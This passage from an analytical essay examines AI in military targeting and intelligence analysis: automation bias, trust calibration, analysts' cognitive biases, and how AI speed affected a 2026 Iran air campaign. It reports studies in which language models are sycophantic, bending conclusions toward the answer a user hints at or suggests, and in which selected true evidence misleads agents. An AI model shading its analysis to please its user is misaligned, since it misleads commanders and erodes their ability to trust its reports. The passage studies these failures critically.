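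Others dispute that approvals were so hasty and that automation bias was mainly to blame. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a Washington Post investigation, write that the early reports of approvals within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets the recommendations of Israel's targeting software, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that the Israeli military has procedural safeguards and promotes critical use of such systems. Georgia Tech (2026) published an analysis arguing that lax rules of engagement probably contributed more than automation bias to excessive civilian deaths.

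Even if the 20-second figure is right, it does not establish automation bias. One officer might approve a name quickly because they believe Lavender is almost never wrong. Another might know that one name in ten is wrong and approve it anyway because the rules allow it. The second officer's trust is calibrated, but just as many innocent people end up on the list. Better training or a clearer display might change the first officer's behaviour, but only a change in the rules would change the second's.

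The allegations about Lavender are also compatible with the reluctance that Shandler and colleagues found. Their participants judged scenarios in a study, where nobody was demanding more targets and mistakes were harmless. They may also have been more careful because they knew researchers would examine their answers. An officer reviewing hundreds of names a week has far more opportunity to become complacent. Investigators would need the system's logs to settle the matter, including the time spent on each name, the share of names that officers rejected, and the share of approved names that were wrong.

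### Keeping trust calibrated

The usual safeguard is to require a human decision, but the Patriot incidents are a good reason to doubt that this is enough. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. It can even add risk. Navy pilots launching from an aircraft carrier in an F/A-18 are instructed to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy could give that instruction because it knew how the computer performed in one narrow, frequently repeated task, whereas targeting software works under much more varied conditions.

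**Training** has more support from researchers than any other remedy, but none of the three experiments tested it by training some people and not others. The Patriot crews were also well drilled, so the content of the training matters a great deal. Useful practice would include wrong recommendations that seem plausible and correct ones that look odd, so that trainees don't learn simply to reject the machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that reducing one error doesn't necessarily reduce the other, so instructors should score both.

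A force could also plant known errors in routine work to test whether people catch them. It would need many errors, because an officer who accepts 10% of wrong recommendations still has a 12% chance of catching all 20 planted errors, so someone who regularly makes such mistakes could pass a short test. Pooling results across a whole unit would produce a useful estimate sooner. Planted targets would have to stay well away from any system that can fire.

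Warnings alone seem to be a weak remedy for too much trust. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and further checks. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

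Confidence displays could help people decide which advice to check. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the cadets' response to the description, though sensible, did not help them because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

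If a display showed 90% confidence for answers that were right 60% of the time, users would trust those answers too much and be worse off than with no number. Developers therefore have to check the stated confidence against results, and repeat the check when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes. A confidence display may also do little to persuade sceptics. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI's testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI.

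Explaining AI recommendations has mixed results. In a 2023 National Intelligence University monograph, experienced professionals were more accurate with an AI agent whose recommendations were easier to explain, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts accepted more recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, which is worrying because changing the presentation does not make the advice more correct.

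Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that supports designs that make users verify the advice themselves. The research also suggests that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For an analyst looking at a box marked "launcher", a second image from another sensor is probably more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the object is a launcher.

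An **independent first judgement** prevents the AI's answer from influencing the person's initial view, and it leaves a record of which was right when they disagreed. The aircraft experiments required every participant to make one, so they cannot show whether it helps. In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own judgement first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it against a good correction, and a crew facing a missile does not have time for a separate first judgement.

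Checking a sample would take less time. In the earlier example of 1,470 alerts, analysts could judge one in 20 without seeing the software's label, which would take about 74 minutes at a minute each. Including some images that the software had not flagged would also reveal errors of omission, which ordinary review of alerts cannot detect.

**Loss of skill** is the hardest of these problems to study because it takes years, whereas the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes. The best military evidence again comes from Patriot. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track all the aircraft around them "have atrophied".

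The briefing attributed the problem to the focus of the training, not to automation, so it does not prove that using AI erodes judgement. But it shows how a force can lose a skill without noticing until a war requires it. Analysts who only approve or reject boxes will get little practice at finding launchers in raw video, and their results with the software could stay high for years while their own ability declined. A force could detect the decline by regularly testing them without the software and comparing the scores from year to year.

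## How AI changes the mental shortcuts of analysts

Analysts made predictable errors of judgement long before they had AI. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 on what psychologists had learned about these errors. Heuer notes that warning people about a bias does not reliably remove it. Software might do better, because it can search every report and starts without an earlier estimate that could bias it. However, human biases can still affect which data people collect, what they ask the software, and how they interpret its confident prose.

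### Confirmation bias and competing hypotheses

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to give that evidence too much weight. Before the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts settled early on the conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, according to post-mortems cited in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025).

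Careful people can do this without noticing. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer describes an analyst who picks the explanation that seems most likely, finds plenty of reports that fit it and stops looking, even though the same reports may fit other explanations just as well.

Heuer's remedy is to compare all the explanations at once. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence in a table, including anything that should have happened but did not. The analyst then checks which hypotheses each piece of evidence contradicts, and drops evidence that fits them all. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it becomes the tentative favourite. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking would survive if a key report were wrong, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

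Suppose several missile launchers have left their base. The enemy may be preparing an attack, holding an exercise, or dispersing the launchers to protect them from a strike.

| Report | Attack | Exercise | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launchers left at night | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fuel trucks went with them | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The crews stopped using their radios | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
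| The warheads are still in storage | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| The launchers are out of range of their likely targets | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Reports against | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who expected an attack could stop after the first three reports, because all of them fit an attack. The night departure and the fuel trucks also fit the other explanations, so they don't help the analyst choose. Dispersal fits the reports best, but without the report of radio silence, an exercise would fit equally well. If the enemy planted the report about the warheads, the case against an attack is weaker than it looks.

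American and British handbooks for analysts include the analysis of competing hypotheses, but a randomised test of the technique was discouraging. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, 25 of whom first received half a day's training in the technique. All 50 then judged which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. Nine of the trained analysts and eight of the untrained ones chose the most likely tribe, compared with about six in each group if they had guessed.

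The training did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained, and 15 checked how much their answer depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the trained group's probability estimates in the same experiment were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

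A sample of 50 could easily miss a modest benefit. The task also supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether the technique helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its most useful part. Dhami and colleagues expect the technique to do even worse on messy real problems, but their experiment cannot show whether it does when the right hypothesis is not on the list.

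Practice with feedback looks more promising. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave 71 national risk analysts and 118 students about 40 minutes of training, including a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the test items. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing similar questions twice. Dhami and colleagues cite a training video game that gave players personal feedback and had an effect lasting at least two months.

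### Leading questions and models that agree

A language model can suggest ten reasons why the launchers left their base in less time than an analyst needs to write down three. *Before the Action* (2026) tests this ability in 15 models on 988 cases, with and without a library of 12 structured techniques that includes Heuer's. The benchmark scores the hypotheses, not the judgement of an analyst who reads them. A longer list may plausibly make analysts less attached to their favourite hypothesis, but a list that puts that hypothesis first and describes it best could have the opposite effect.

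The evidence is better on what happens when the analyst's question already contains an answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), models answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models compared. The other three, all Claude models, showed no detectable loss.

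The six models went wrong in different ways. When given a wrong suggestion, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were 56 and 41 points less likely to find the opposing evidence in their searches. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found it about as often as without the suggestion but still gave more wrong answers. Better search instructions might therefore help the OpenAI models and do little for the others. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for counter-evidence or read both sides, sometimes a model opened more of the opposing documents but became less accurate.

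The experiment's documents were about 17 words long and each collection held fewer than 30 of them, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real intelligence database. The direction of the effect is still a concern for Maven, which replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and other companies in 2026. Maven's model versions and instructions may differ from those in the experiment, but the Pentagon could run the same test on its own models.

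A user can also bias a model without proposing an answer. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user, and companies may encourage it by training models on ratings from people who like to hear that they are right. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked 14 models to analyse simulated data, with a known true effect, on hospital prices before and after a merger. When the prompt hinted at the result the user wanted, models shifted their conclusions away from the evidence, although the data were identical. The models that were most accurate without a hint were often the most susceptible to one.

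Allen and Peterson suspect that skill at reading a question closely also makes a model more responsive to what the user seems to want. Their explanation is reasonable, but the link is not inevitable. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, Claude Opus 5 withstood a wrong suggestion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, lost 42 points. A high score on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will contradict a senior officer.

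An analyst can reduce the risk of steering the model toward an expected answer by asking why the launchers left instead of asking for signs of an attack. A unit can measure this effect by giving the model the same reports twice, once with a hint that the commander expects an attack and once with a hint that he expects an exercise. If the model's conclusion changes, the hint influenced it.

### Anchoring

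An anchor is a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment Heuer describes, students started from an arbitrary figure and estimated what percentage of United Nations members were in Africa. Those who started from 10% gave an average estimate of 25%, and those who started from 65% gave an average of 45%.

Intelligence analysts often start from a predecessor's estimate. If last year's estimate of an enemy's tank production was 400 a year, a new analyst with evidence for 200 may settle on 300. Heuer adds that analysts who set a range by moving up and down from one best guess tend to make it too narrow, so the true figure falls outside it more often than they expect.

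AI advice can sharply reduce anchoring. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the team's experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. Participants saw either 100 or 50,000, knowing the number was random, and then estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without AI, but by 2,000 among those who had to consult a chatbot before answering.

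However, the number of births is a published figure, about 9,900 a day, which the chatbot could probably supply, while the enemy's true tank production is not published anywhere. Also, 70% of the AI group finished, compared with 94% of those without AI, and the people who stayed in the AI group may have been more patient. The result is good evidence that AI helps people look up known figures, but much weaker evidence that it helps them estimate uncertain ones.

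The same chatbot worsened the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look attractive. It identified the decoy in a choice of magazine subscriptions, then recommended the option the decoy was there to promote. A staff could accidentally set up the same comparison by putting a plainly bad plan next to its favourite. BIT later gave participants new problems without AI, some with a decoy and some with money already spent. Those who had used AI earlier did no better than those who had not, so the advice had not taught them to avoid either error.

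Language models can also anchor on information they see first. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the first page of search results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Putting the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. When the researchers instead gave the models all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one model.

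Some of this happens because a model stops reading too early. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but chose it 43% of the time when it did not. MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document, so making it read more would not be enough. Supplying the full text is a sensible precaution with either model when the file of reports is small, but a search across Maven's 179 feeds will always have to list some result first.

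Two other papers suggest that a simple fix is unlikely. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that none of the remedies tested removed anchoring from language models, though having the models reason before answering helped most. The title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) indicates that asking a model for several estimates instead of one does not reliably reduce bias either.

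Old labels can act as anchors too. If a database lists a building as an ammunition store, trucks newly reported outside will look like an ammunition delivery. The label may be an analyst's guess from years ago, but on a shared map it looks the same as a confirmed fact. Showing each label's date and source beside it would at least let readers judge how much to trust it.

A fluent first draft is a stronger anchor than a number alone because it also influences which questions seem important and which evidence appears at all. The Army War College team's flawed plan is an anecdotal example. An accurate draft may do no harm, as with the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, so the danger is that a draft can read well even when it is wrong.

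Heuer suggests ignoring earlier estimates and rethinking the problem from scratch, but admits that no experiment had shown that people can do this. A language model can do it if the user leaves the old estimate out of the prompt. If the new estimate is 200 tanks and the old one was 400, the analyst at least has a reason to find out where the 400 came from.

### Availability

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Heuer gives the example of two CIA officers, one of whom knew Aldrich Ames, a colleague who spied for Moscow. The one who knew Ames will probably rate the risk of another traitor higher, although both have the same evidence. When American leaders considered sending troops to Vietnam, they readily recalled two precedents from elsewhere that favoured intervention: the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful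 intervention in Korea.

Software that searches thousands of reports does not depend on which ones an analyst remembers. In the closest military test, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen soldiers had a tool that answered questions in ordinary language, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had a basic keyword search. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful.

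The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it, and their probability estimates were somewhat closer to those of seven experienced analysts. The gain was clearest on short factual questions, such as who controlled the town. The researchers found no reliable difference on questions that required an argument from conflicting sources. The experiment supports the claim that AI helps people under time pressure find facts they would otherwise miss, but it did not measure availability bias. The analysts' answers also served as the answer key, so an error they shared would have counted as correct.

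Finding more sources can make forecasts worse. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts with the platform used 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The rise was greatest when they had a heavy workload. The researchers attribute it to the difficulty of combining a more balanced mix of information. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it examined forecasts of company earnings rather than troop movements, but military analysts have the same problem whenever a better search returns 200 relevant reports and they have time to read only 20.

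Searching every report also cannot correct for reports that nobody collected. Suppose drones make 100 flights over the north of a country and spot launchers 90 times, and make 10 flights over the south and spot them 20 times. A summary of all 110 sightings would correctly place most of them in the north, even though launchers turned up more than twice as often per flight in the south. Correcting for this requires the flight records, so a language model that reads only the sightings cannot do it.

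Training data can be skewed in the same way. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, give the example of a model trained on rural areas and then used in a city. They teach at a US Army staff school and offer an argument rather than test results, but the problem applies to any detector that learned what is normal in a different place.

An enemy can exploit skewed collection using only true information. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested 14 models acting as analysts and showed that selected true information could mislead them. Most of the models were small or older, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Still, checking each report for accuracy would not expose this kind of deception, because every report would be true.

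AI may also make some events too easy to imagine. Heuer observed that writing a detailed scenario makes the event seem more probable to the person who wrote it. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to be true in full. If a scenario needs three independent events, each with a 70% chance, its probability is 34%, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24%. Readers tend to average the probabilities instead, so their estimate stays nearer 70%. A language model can write a vivid scenario in seconds, so analysts will probably see many more of them. Printing the multiplied probability at the top of each one would help.

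Summaries can have the opposite fault and hide the unusual. Deep Paper, a website of research summaries, describes a study in which a language model identified topics in policy interviews. The model captured the broad themes but missed rare remarks, such as a brief concern about surveillance, that might have mattered most. In *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026), Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that models built to give the likeliest response discourage the intuitive leaps that help experienced intelligence analysts spot exceptions. His warning is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of analysts at work. A simple safeguard is to ask for the five reports that fit the summary least.

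### Neglect of base rates

A base rate is how common something is before any evidence about the case at hand. Heuer explains why it matters with an example from the Vietnam War, in which a fighter attacks an American aircraft at dusk. The American pilot says the fighter was Cambodian. The pilot identified 80% of aircraft correctly in tests, and 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese.

The chance that the fighter was Cambodian is 41%, though most people put it at 80%. In 100 such encounters, 15 fighters would be Cambodian, and the pilot would recognise 12 of them. The pilot would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese fighters for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" sightings would be right. Most of the launcher detector's alerts were false for the same reason. The pilot's test used equal numbers of each aircraft, and 80% of "Cambodian" calls would have been correct under those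 conditions.

Software can do this calculation instantly and show the result as "12 of 29" instead of as percentages. People neglect base rates less when they see counts of cases, according to research reviewed in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Analysts who use AI will therefore probably benefit, though the evidence comes from people reading the numbers without AI. Language models sometimes weigh base rates properly and sometimes judge by resemblance, so it is safer to have ordinary software do the arithmetic.

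Heuer's technique for reducing confirmation bias can make analysts more likely to neglect base rates. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues, 13 of the 25 untrained analysts used the base rates, which were the sizes of the tribes, but only three of the 25 analysts trained in the technique did. The technique has no step for base rates, and analysts who followed it seem to have left them out.

The launcher table also leaves out the base rate. Suppose that of the last 20 times launchers left this base, 18 were exercises, one was a dispersal and one was an attack. Suppose also that crews stop using their radios in a fifth of exercises and in every dispersal, and that the other reports are equally likely in both. An exercise is then 3.6 times as likely as a dispersal (18 × 0.2 against 1 × 1), but the table put dispersal first because nothing contradicted it. A tool that filled in such tables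 automatically would repeat this mistake faster, unless its designers added a row for the base rate.

A base rate can also be out of date. If Cambodia had moved more fighters into the area, so that half were now Cambodian, the pilot's report would have an 80% chance of being right. Software still using the old base rate would put the chance at 41%, which could lead the analyst to reject a report that was probably right. Base rates change fastest at the start of a war, when an enemy stops holding exercises and starts preparing attacks, so a warning system that relies on peacetime records will be most misleading just when a commander needs it.

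### When several analysts share one model's error

Analysts who all consult the same model do not give a commander independent opinions, and the loss can outweigh what each of them gains from the model. In this hypothetical example, five analysts each answer a yes-or-no question, and the commander follows the majority:

| How the analysts work | Each analyst is right | Majority is right | All five are wrong together |
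|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with independent errors | 70% | 84% | 0.2% |
| All adopt the answer of one model | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Each adopts the answer of a different model, with independent errors | 80% | 94% | 0.03% |

With one shared model, every analyst improves by ten points, yet the group becomes less accurate. A trial that tested analysts one at a time would record only the improvement. Worse for a commander, the last column shows that all five analysts would be wrong on one question in five when they share the model. Five independent analysts would almost never all be wrong, so their agreement would be strong evidence.

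Real analysts would fall somewhere between these cases because they reject some answers and the models' errors are correlated. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, one misleading document at the top of the search results drew nine of the ten models towards the same wrong answer. Five analysts using five different models could therefore still share an error if the models all started from the same search results. Buying models from several suppliers offers limited protection against a bad search ranking or an old label.

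Shared writing tools also remove clues that used to reveal when reports had the same source. Dehghani told Washington Technology that language models remove signs of who wrote a text, along with some of the context readers need to evaluate it. Three reports in the same polished style might come from three informants or from one rumour that three officers ran through the same model. A record of the original documents behind each report would show whether the sources were separate.

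To keep some of their judgments independent, a unit could have one or two of the five analysts work without the model, or give the others different sets of reports to start from. It could then compare how often the analysts agree with how often they are right. If agreement rises much faster than accuracy after the unit starts using a new model, the analysts are probably repeating its mistakes.

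## How faster analysis becomes an advantage over an opponent

Faster analysis helps a commander only if it leads to an earlier decision, the decision leads to an earlier attack, and the attack serves the aims of the war. Any of these steps can fail even when the analysis is correct. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on their first day in Iran, but AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported in late August that there was still no way out of the war in sight.

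### A decision cycle of 120 minutes

Suppose, using invented figures, that a headquarters takes 120 minutes to find and strike a missile launcher, and that AI then makes the first two steps ten times faster.

| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | 60 | 6 |
| Prepare options | 20 | 2 |
| Approve the strike | 20 | 20 |
| Carry it out | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 48 |

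The whole cycle is only 2.5 times faster because AI did not shorten the last 40 minutes. Even if identification and options took no time, the cycle would be only three times faster.

Approval now takes 42% of the cycle, up from 17%. Software that made the first two steps 100 times faster instead of ten would save only another seven minutes. Cutting approval from 20 minutes to two would save 18 and needs no new equipment. A commander under orders to go faster will therefore look to shorten human review next, even if nobody set out to weaken it.

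Whether the 72 saved minutes matter depends on the target. A launcher that stays in place for 90 minutes escapes the slow cycle but not the fast one. The faster cycle makes no difference against a launcher that leaves after half an hour, which escapes either way, or against a bunker, which can't move. For the 90-minute launcher, the commander could also spend up to 40 of the saved minutes on extra checks and still strike in time.

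### How long a reviewer has

A headquarters handles many targets at once, so the length of one cycle doesn't measure how much attention each target gets. With ten reviewers on duty at all times, a headquarters has 14,400 minutes of review time a day. That allows 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000, the highest capacity anyone has claimed for Maven.

To keep the 20-minute approval from the example, the headquarters would need about 14 reviewers on duty at 1,000 targets a day and about 70 at 5,000. With eight-hour shifts, it would need roughly 42 and 210 people in total. If a lawyer and an intelligence officer both examine every target, these numbers double. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of a day's 1,000 targets came within four hours, ten reviewers would have less than five minutes for each.

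In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan worries that judgment under such pressure becomes procedural, and that officers still sign off but have no time to question what the software recommends. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

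### The pace of the strikes on Iran

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel struck over 750 more. After day 10, the US pace settled at 300 to 500 a day. Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that US Central Command counted more than 5,000 targets struck in the first ten days. The last column of the table below applies the hypothetical ten reviewers to the actual pace.

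| Period | US targets per day | Minutes per target for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 14 |
| Average of the first 10 days | about 500 | 29 |
| Day 11 to the end of week three | 300–500 | 29–48 |
| Average of the first 38 days | about 340 | 42 |

At the settled pace, the headquarters would have had time for a fairly careful review if it had ten reviewers with good information to check against.

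The first-day figure is poor evidence of fast analysis, although people usually cite it as proof of what AI can do. US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had kept for years, so analysts had identified many of the targets long before the war. An old list also needs checking for changes, and one of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab.

Other preparations also mattered. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes how the Pentagon spent months moving thousands of troops and hundreds of advanced fighter jets into position. Before that, the United States had built a regional network of air defences and gained access to partners' bases.

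The pace picked up between days 7 and 10, largely because the US had gained air superiority. Damage to Iran's air defences let US aircraft fly over large parts of the country with few limits. They could then drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each instead of the long-range missiles used in earlier strikes, which cost around $3.5 million each. Those missiles were also scarce, and the Navy was due to receive only 110 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 2026 fiscal year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years to replace the 850 reported fired in CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury*.

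CSIS offers several reasons why the pace then levelled off. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The rate of adding targets also probably fell as the original list ran out, because analysts have to identify, validate and plan for each new one. Maven should help most with this last problem. The daily totals could mean that it removed the wait for new targets, so that aircraft and crews set the pace, or that analysts were still holding up the campaign.

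Comparing the Iran campaign with another war does not isolate AI's effect either. Israel announced 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its bombing of Gaza, or about 478 a day. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates that this was less than half the combined US and Israeli pace in the first four days in Iran. Both campaigns used AI targeting software, so the gap probably has more to do with the Iran campaign having two air forces and a prepared target list.

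People close to the Iran campaign told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, sped up the campaign and reduced Iran's ability to strike back, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when AFP asked how Maven had performed.

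AI very likely saved staff a great deal of work, but it is much less clear that it led US forces to strike many more targets. In an analysis for Georgia Tech, Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer who studies military technology, credits decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, coordinating forces and assessing damage, without which the software would have had little to speed up. The most useful evidence would be the time from detection to strike for mobile launchers, with and without Maven.

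### Targets struck and aims achieved

The fast start had a military effect. Iran's missile and drone launches fell by about 90% within 100 hours, according to Heinrichs in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*.

Destroyed missiles can explain only part of that fall. A month into the war, US sources told Reuters that a third of Iran's arsenal was gone and another third was probably damaged, destroyed or buried (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). Israel said it had disabled 70% of the ballistic missile launchers by day 16, which would have kept many surviving missiles on the ground. CSIS adds that strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted command, and that Iran may have been rationing what it had left. If Iran was rationing, part of the fall was deliberate, and Iran could launch more later.

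The war's aims went well beyond launch rates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States wanted to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and ensure that it never has nuclear weapons. Pakistan Today's *Trump's Iran war goals only partly achieved* (2026) reported that by mid-June the damage to Iran's military was significant but the nuclear and political goals were unresolved. The two governments agreed a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum on 17 June, but the Inspector General found that by the end of June talks had stalled and hostilities continued. By then the operation had cost an estimated $33.4 billion, two-thirds of it for munitions.

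Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the air campaign tactically impressive, but notes that the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, was closed as the war dragged on. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, breaks down part of the White House's total of 13,000 targets into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This count does not measure strategic success, because all of those strikes could have succeeded without reopening the strait or settling the future of Iran's nuclear programme.

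Faster targeting may still have been useful, since a slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles and the United States with heavier losses. But the link between faster analysis and results was much stronger for destroying launchers than for achieving war aims.

### Why cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) offers an explanation for this gap. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond roughly to Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

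A small formula separates the two. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a launcher, *V* the value of destroying a launcher, and *C* the cost of hitting something harmless. If the only choice is to strike or not, striking is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

Suppose the software estimates *p* at 80%. If hitting something harmless is as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the threshold is 50% and the commander should strike. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90% and the commander should not strike. Better software can improve the estimate of *p*, but more footage cannot determine the right value of *C*.

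When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of the things they use with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment complements prediction in the same way. A headquarters that receives 1,000 predictions a day instead of ten has 100 times as many occasions to decide what an outcome is worth.

A commander can sometimes make that judgment once, in advance, and apply it as a rule to every case. This favours automation and gives more power to the people at the top. It works if the cases are alike. If one launcher is beside a hospital and another is on the border of a neutral country, the rule will fit badly and a more junior officer has to judge the case on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how far these conditions hold:

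| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when software picks a wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Guided weapons followed the same pattern. They let smaller forces hit more targets, but choosing those targets took larger headquarters and better-educated staff. In their 2022 International Security article, *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay add that good data and clear judgment may both be missing in war, so they expect AI-enabled conflict to involve a lot of uncertainty and controversy.

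The argument predates today's language models, which can draft a plan and also propose values for *V* and *C*. This weakens the claim that machines only predict, but it doesn't change the question of who has authority over the values. Someone still has to be accountable for them, and a formula hidden in the software is a poor way to settle who that is.

A more practical objection is that armed forces may not supply more judgment even when it becomes more valuable. A headquarters that goes from 1,000 targets to 5,000 needs five times as many judgments, but with the same ten reviewers, each judgment would get a fifth of the time.

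Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever opponent to change the problem once software becomes good at solving it. Iran's response fits this expectation, since the US could find launchers quickly but Iran was using the price of oil to put pressure on the US. According to CSIS, nearly 70% of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil facilities. A weaker country might do this against any superior air force, though, so the example is not strong evidence about AI in particular.

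### When speed decides

One view is that speed is the deciding factor in battle. Admiral Cooper said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells a system that shortens the time from detection to strike, went further and said that cutting that time from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

Military planners saw speed as an advantage long before AI. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) treats the Iran war as the latest step in a long effort to shorten the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. In 2000, the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command wanted to destroy newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes", according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

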